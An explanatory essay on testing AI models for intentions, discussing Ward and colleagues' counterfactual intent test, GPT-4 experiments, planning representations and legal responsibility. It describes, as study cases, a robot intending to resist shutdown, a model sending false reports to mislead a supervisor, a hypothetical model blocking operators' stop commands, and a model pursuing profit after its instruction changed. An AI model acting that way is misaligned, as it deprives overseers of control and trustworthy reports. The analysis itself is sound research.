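They should also check that the model keeps its plan for good reasons. It should stick to the plan when an irrelevant message arrives and revise it when the pilot reports turbulence. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit in the investment test after its instruction had changed, which looks more like blind commitment than sensible planning.

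### Removing the reason for an action

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a formal test for the intention with which an agent acts. In its simplest version, an agent that takes action $a$ intends outcome $o$ if some other action $a'$ would be just as good for the agent, provided that $a'$ were also certain to cause $o$. In simplified notation, the condition is

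$$U(a) \le U_o(a')$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected value of the action the agent takes, and $U_o(a')$ is the expected value of the alternative with $o$ guaranteed. The idea is that an agent loses its reason to act if it would get what it was after anyway.

Suppose the air traffic model values separation at 100 and the extra fuel at -2. Ordering the descent is then worth 98, and doing nothing is worth 0. We apply the test by guaranteeing that one result of the descent happens even if the model does nothing.

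| Result guaranteed anyway | Value of doing nothing | Value of ordering the descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98 |
| Separation | 100 | 98 |
| Extra fuel use | -2 | 98 |

The model intended to keep the flights apart, because it would do better by doing nothing if they were going to stay apart anyway. It did not intend the northbound flight to burn extra fuel, because ordering the descent would still be the better choice if the flight were going to burn that fuel anyway.

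This simple test fails when an action has more than one good effect. Suppose the descent also takes the flight out of turbulence, which the model values at 10. The order is now worth 108. If the tester guarantees only separation, doing nothing is worth 100, so the model would still order the descent. The test would wrongly imply that it didn't intend to separate the aircraft. Ward and colleagues therefore let the tester guarantee several outcomes together. If both separation and a smoother ride are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 110, so the model would no longer order the descent, which means it intended both outcomes.

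The set of outcomes must also be as small as possible. Otherwise, we could add the fuel cost to the set, find that doing nothing is still worth 108, and conclude that the model intended to burn fuel. The first two outcomes are enough without the fuel cost, so it is excluded.

The test counts necessary means as intended. If another aircraft is in the way at 34,000 feet and the model moves it first, the model intends to clear that height, because it wouldn't have moved the aircraft if the height had already been clear. By the same reasoning, a coffee-fetching robot like Russell's intends to resist being switched off, even though it wants only the coffee. If the air traffic model's underlying aim is to follow instructions, it still intends to keep aircraft separated as a way of following this instruction.

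But the test separates intended results from unintended ones, and an unintended result may not have been foreseen. To show that the air traffic model foresaw the extra fuel use, the operators would need further evidence, such as a mention of fuel in its reasoning. They could also tell it that the northbound flight was short of fuel and check whether it chose a turn instead.

### What happened with GPT-4

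Nobody can look up a language model's values and list them in a table like the one above, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test. Observers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does.

They first apply the test to published work on an AI that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the AI, it still headed for the end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the AI's behavior, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. An AI trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passes the test.

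Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained "banana", but continued when the message contained "apple" instead. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

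Ward and colleagues also tested for an intention that nobody had put in the prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

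The banana test is more convincing because the "apple" version acts as a control, showing that merely mentioning a fruit doesn't change GPT-4's behaviour. A similar control for the heart attack would add an irrelevant sentence, for example that a plumber was on the way.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. They compare this with a man who, while driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He kills the person he wanted to kill, but not in the way he intended. Alternatively, the new sentence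 may have shifted GPT-4's priority from being helpful to avoiding harm.

These possibilities point to a general weakness of the behavioural test. Ward and colleagues prove that it gives the same answer as the original test if the system always makes the best choice, whatever the observers change, and switches to another action only when that action is strictly better. Language models do neither reliably. They sometimes choose a different tool when the order of the list changes, so a changed response may reflect the wording of the guarantee rather than the loss of a reason to act. The behavioural test can also apply to almost anything that adapts. On a loose reading, even a thermostat passes, because it stops heating when the room is already warm.

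To test the air traffic model, the operators could add a message that the neighbouring sector has already turned the eastbound flight, and make the projection show the flights passing 12 miles apart. In control runs, the message would contain only a new radio frequency. If the model usually ordered a descent after the control message but almost never after the message about the turn, that would be good evidence that it orders descents to separate aircraft.

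Even so, such a result would be weak evidence of the kind of commitment Bratman describes. Ward and colleagues say their definition covers commitment because it applies to the choice of a whole policy, including later decisions. But the air traffic model could pass the test at every step without carrying any plan from one step to the next.

### States that resemble intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for intentions inside models. In an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, he discusses his paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", which was still under review at the time. He compares states that researchers have found in models with five typical features of human intentions:

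- They direct behaviour.
- They can concern the next second or the distant future.
- They can be detailed or abstract, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- They commit a person to one course of action.
- They guide and limit further planning.

His first candidate is a "function vector", a pattern of activations that makes a model perform a particular kind of task. If a prompt pairs "rich" with "poor" and "young" with "old", a model will follow "up" with "down". Researchers extracted the pattern responsible for producing opposites and inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common". The model then produced "rare", even though nothing in the text indicated that it should give an opposite.

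Function vectors may be less abstract than this suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same concept point in almost unrelated directions when one is extracted from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A human intention to give the opposite of a word would not normally depend on the format of the question. Opiełka and colleagues did find other patterns that are more stable across formats, which they call concept vectors.

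Williams's second candidate comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report similar effects in models with as few as 1 billion weights. When they altered activations at the end of one line, the model changed its rhyme and the words before it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that probes can predict features such as the length of a response before the model begins to write it.

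Williams thinks that the evidence for planning is fairly strong and that the states direct behaviour in at least some contexts. The evidence is weakest for commitment. Representations of other possible endings, such as "habit", were active at the same time as the "rabbit" representation, and all of them influenced the line. This is closer to having competing desires than to having chosen one. He concludes that the states resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and he doubts that the question always has a clear yes-or-no answer.

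The agent loop may supply some of the missing commitment. The software draws the air traffic model's next action at random, then adds it to the context. A random choice doesn't rule out an intention, since someone who can't choose between two routes may toss a coin and then commit fully to the result. Whether the model intends the outcome depends on what it does afterwards. Almost nothing comes after the final word of the rhyme, but the air traffic model has many more actions to take after ordering a descent, so the operators can check whether it keeps 34,000 feet free and returns the flight to its previous altitude.

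### Meaningless words and real instructions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." What she said seems false, even though a baseball bat is stuck there, because she intended to talk about the animal. They argue that every word needs intentions of this kind, since the same sounds or marks could mean anything in some possible language.

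They accept an "implicit" intention as enough, so a speaker need not think consciously about meaning. They describe this intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that the first concept led her to speak. They argue that language models have no equivalent, because a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever it means and learns from training only which tokens tend to go together. In their view, readers supply the meaning when a model's output seems meaningful, as they might if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand.

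The claim about "bat" holds only for the numbers that represent a token when it enters the model. Later layers combine them with information from the earlier text, so the activations for "bat" are different after "cricket" than after "cave". The claim about training is also too simple for models whose training rewarded the results of their actions. But neither point shows that a model's activations are about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that the same pattern of numbers could represent many different things, much as one circuit can control a light or carry out a step in logic.

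A tool call can have a definite effect even if the model means nothing by it. The operators decided that `"value": 34000` in an altitude instruction stands for feet, and their software turns it into words that a pilot understands. The aircraft would still descend if the model had no communicative intentions. So the premise that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions doesn't rule out tool calls being effective or serving a goal.

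The argument against implicit intentions is a more serious objection. If nothing in the model represents aircraft, the model can't intend to keep aircraft apart, whatever its tool calls achieve. But by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an implicit intention needs only a representation that drives behaviour. Researchers have changed models' tool calls by altering the models' activations, so some internal states drive these actions. It is still disputed whether any of those states represent aircraft.

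Lederman and Mahowald's case for inherited meaning depends on the model being sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means something quite different by them. A model trained on those sentences would end up with the same weights and give the same answers, so its output doesn't depend on what the words mean.

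Suppose someone secretly reconnects `send_instruction` so that it orders catering. The air traffic model would make the same first call as before, but the next projection would still show the conflict, and a capable model would try something else. Its later actions depend on what is happening to the aircraft, and a collection of sentences can't provide that connection to the world.

This contact doesn't prove that the model represents aircraft, since the model would behave the same way if a simulator returned the same readings. But so would a human controller in a perfect simulator, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never intended anything about aircraft. The argument therefore has less force against a model that acts through tools than against one that only produces text.

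### Intent and responsibility

Suppose the northbound flight descends into turbulence that another pilot had reported, and a passenger breaks an arm. The air traffic model would have ordered the descent even if the injury had been certain to happen without it, so by Ward and colleagues' test it didn't intend the injury. Only some judgements about the case depend on whether the model intended the injury.

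The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* says that moral judgements of actions mainly concern intentional ones, but that people can also deserve blame for harm they didn't intend, as when a drunk driver accidentally injures someone. The law makes similar distinctions. Murder usually requires intent or something close to it, whereas negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. In many countries, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it didn't intend or foresee that harm.

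Lying also depends on intent. If the model reports that a conflict is over when it isn't, the report may be a mistake or an attempt to mislead the supervisor. Ward and colleagues' test could help distinguish the two. Investigators could arrange for the supervisor to believe the conflict is over whatever the model reports, then check whether the model still had a reason to send the false report.

The law's idea of intent can be broader than the test's. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, from indirect intent, which can also cover side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance may not care whether the passengers die. He would still plant the bomb if their deaths were guaranteed anyway but the payment wasn't, so he doesn't intend the deaths by Ward and colleagues' definition, but the law can still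 treat him as a murderer. A developer therefore couldn't use the test alone to show that a system's harmful side effects were unintended in the legal sense.

Intent also doesn't make a system responsible in the way an adult is. A toddler may fully intend to pour juice over a laptop, but we don't hold her responsible in the same way, because she doesn't understand enough about the harm. The air traffic model's responsibility would also depend on whether it could understand why injuring passengers is wrong and change what it does for that reason, which none of the tests of intention measures.

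Even if the model were responsible for the injury, its makers and operators could be too. Courts can hold an employer liable for what an employee does in the course of her work, even if she acted intentionally. The operators chose to send the model's instructions straight to pilots. If they gave it no weather data, or never tested whether it took pilots' reports of turbulence into account, those were their own failures, whatever the model intended.

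Evidence of intent could even strengthen the case against the makers. Suppose tests before deployment had shown that the model would block an operator's stop command whenever the command interfered with keeping aircraft apart. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model would intend to block the command as a means to its goal. If it later blocked a stop command in service and someone was hurt, the makers could hardly say they had no warning.
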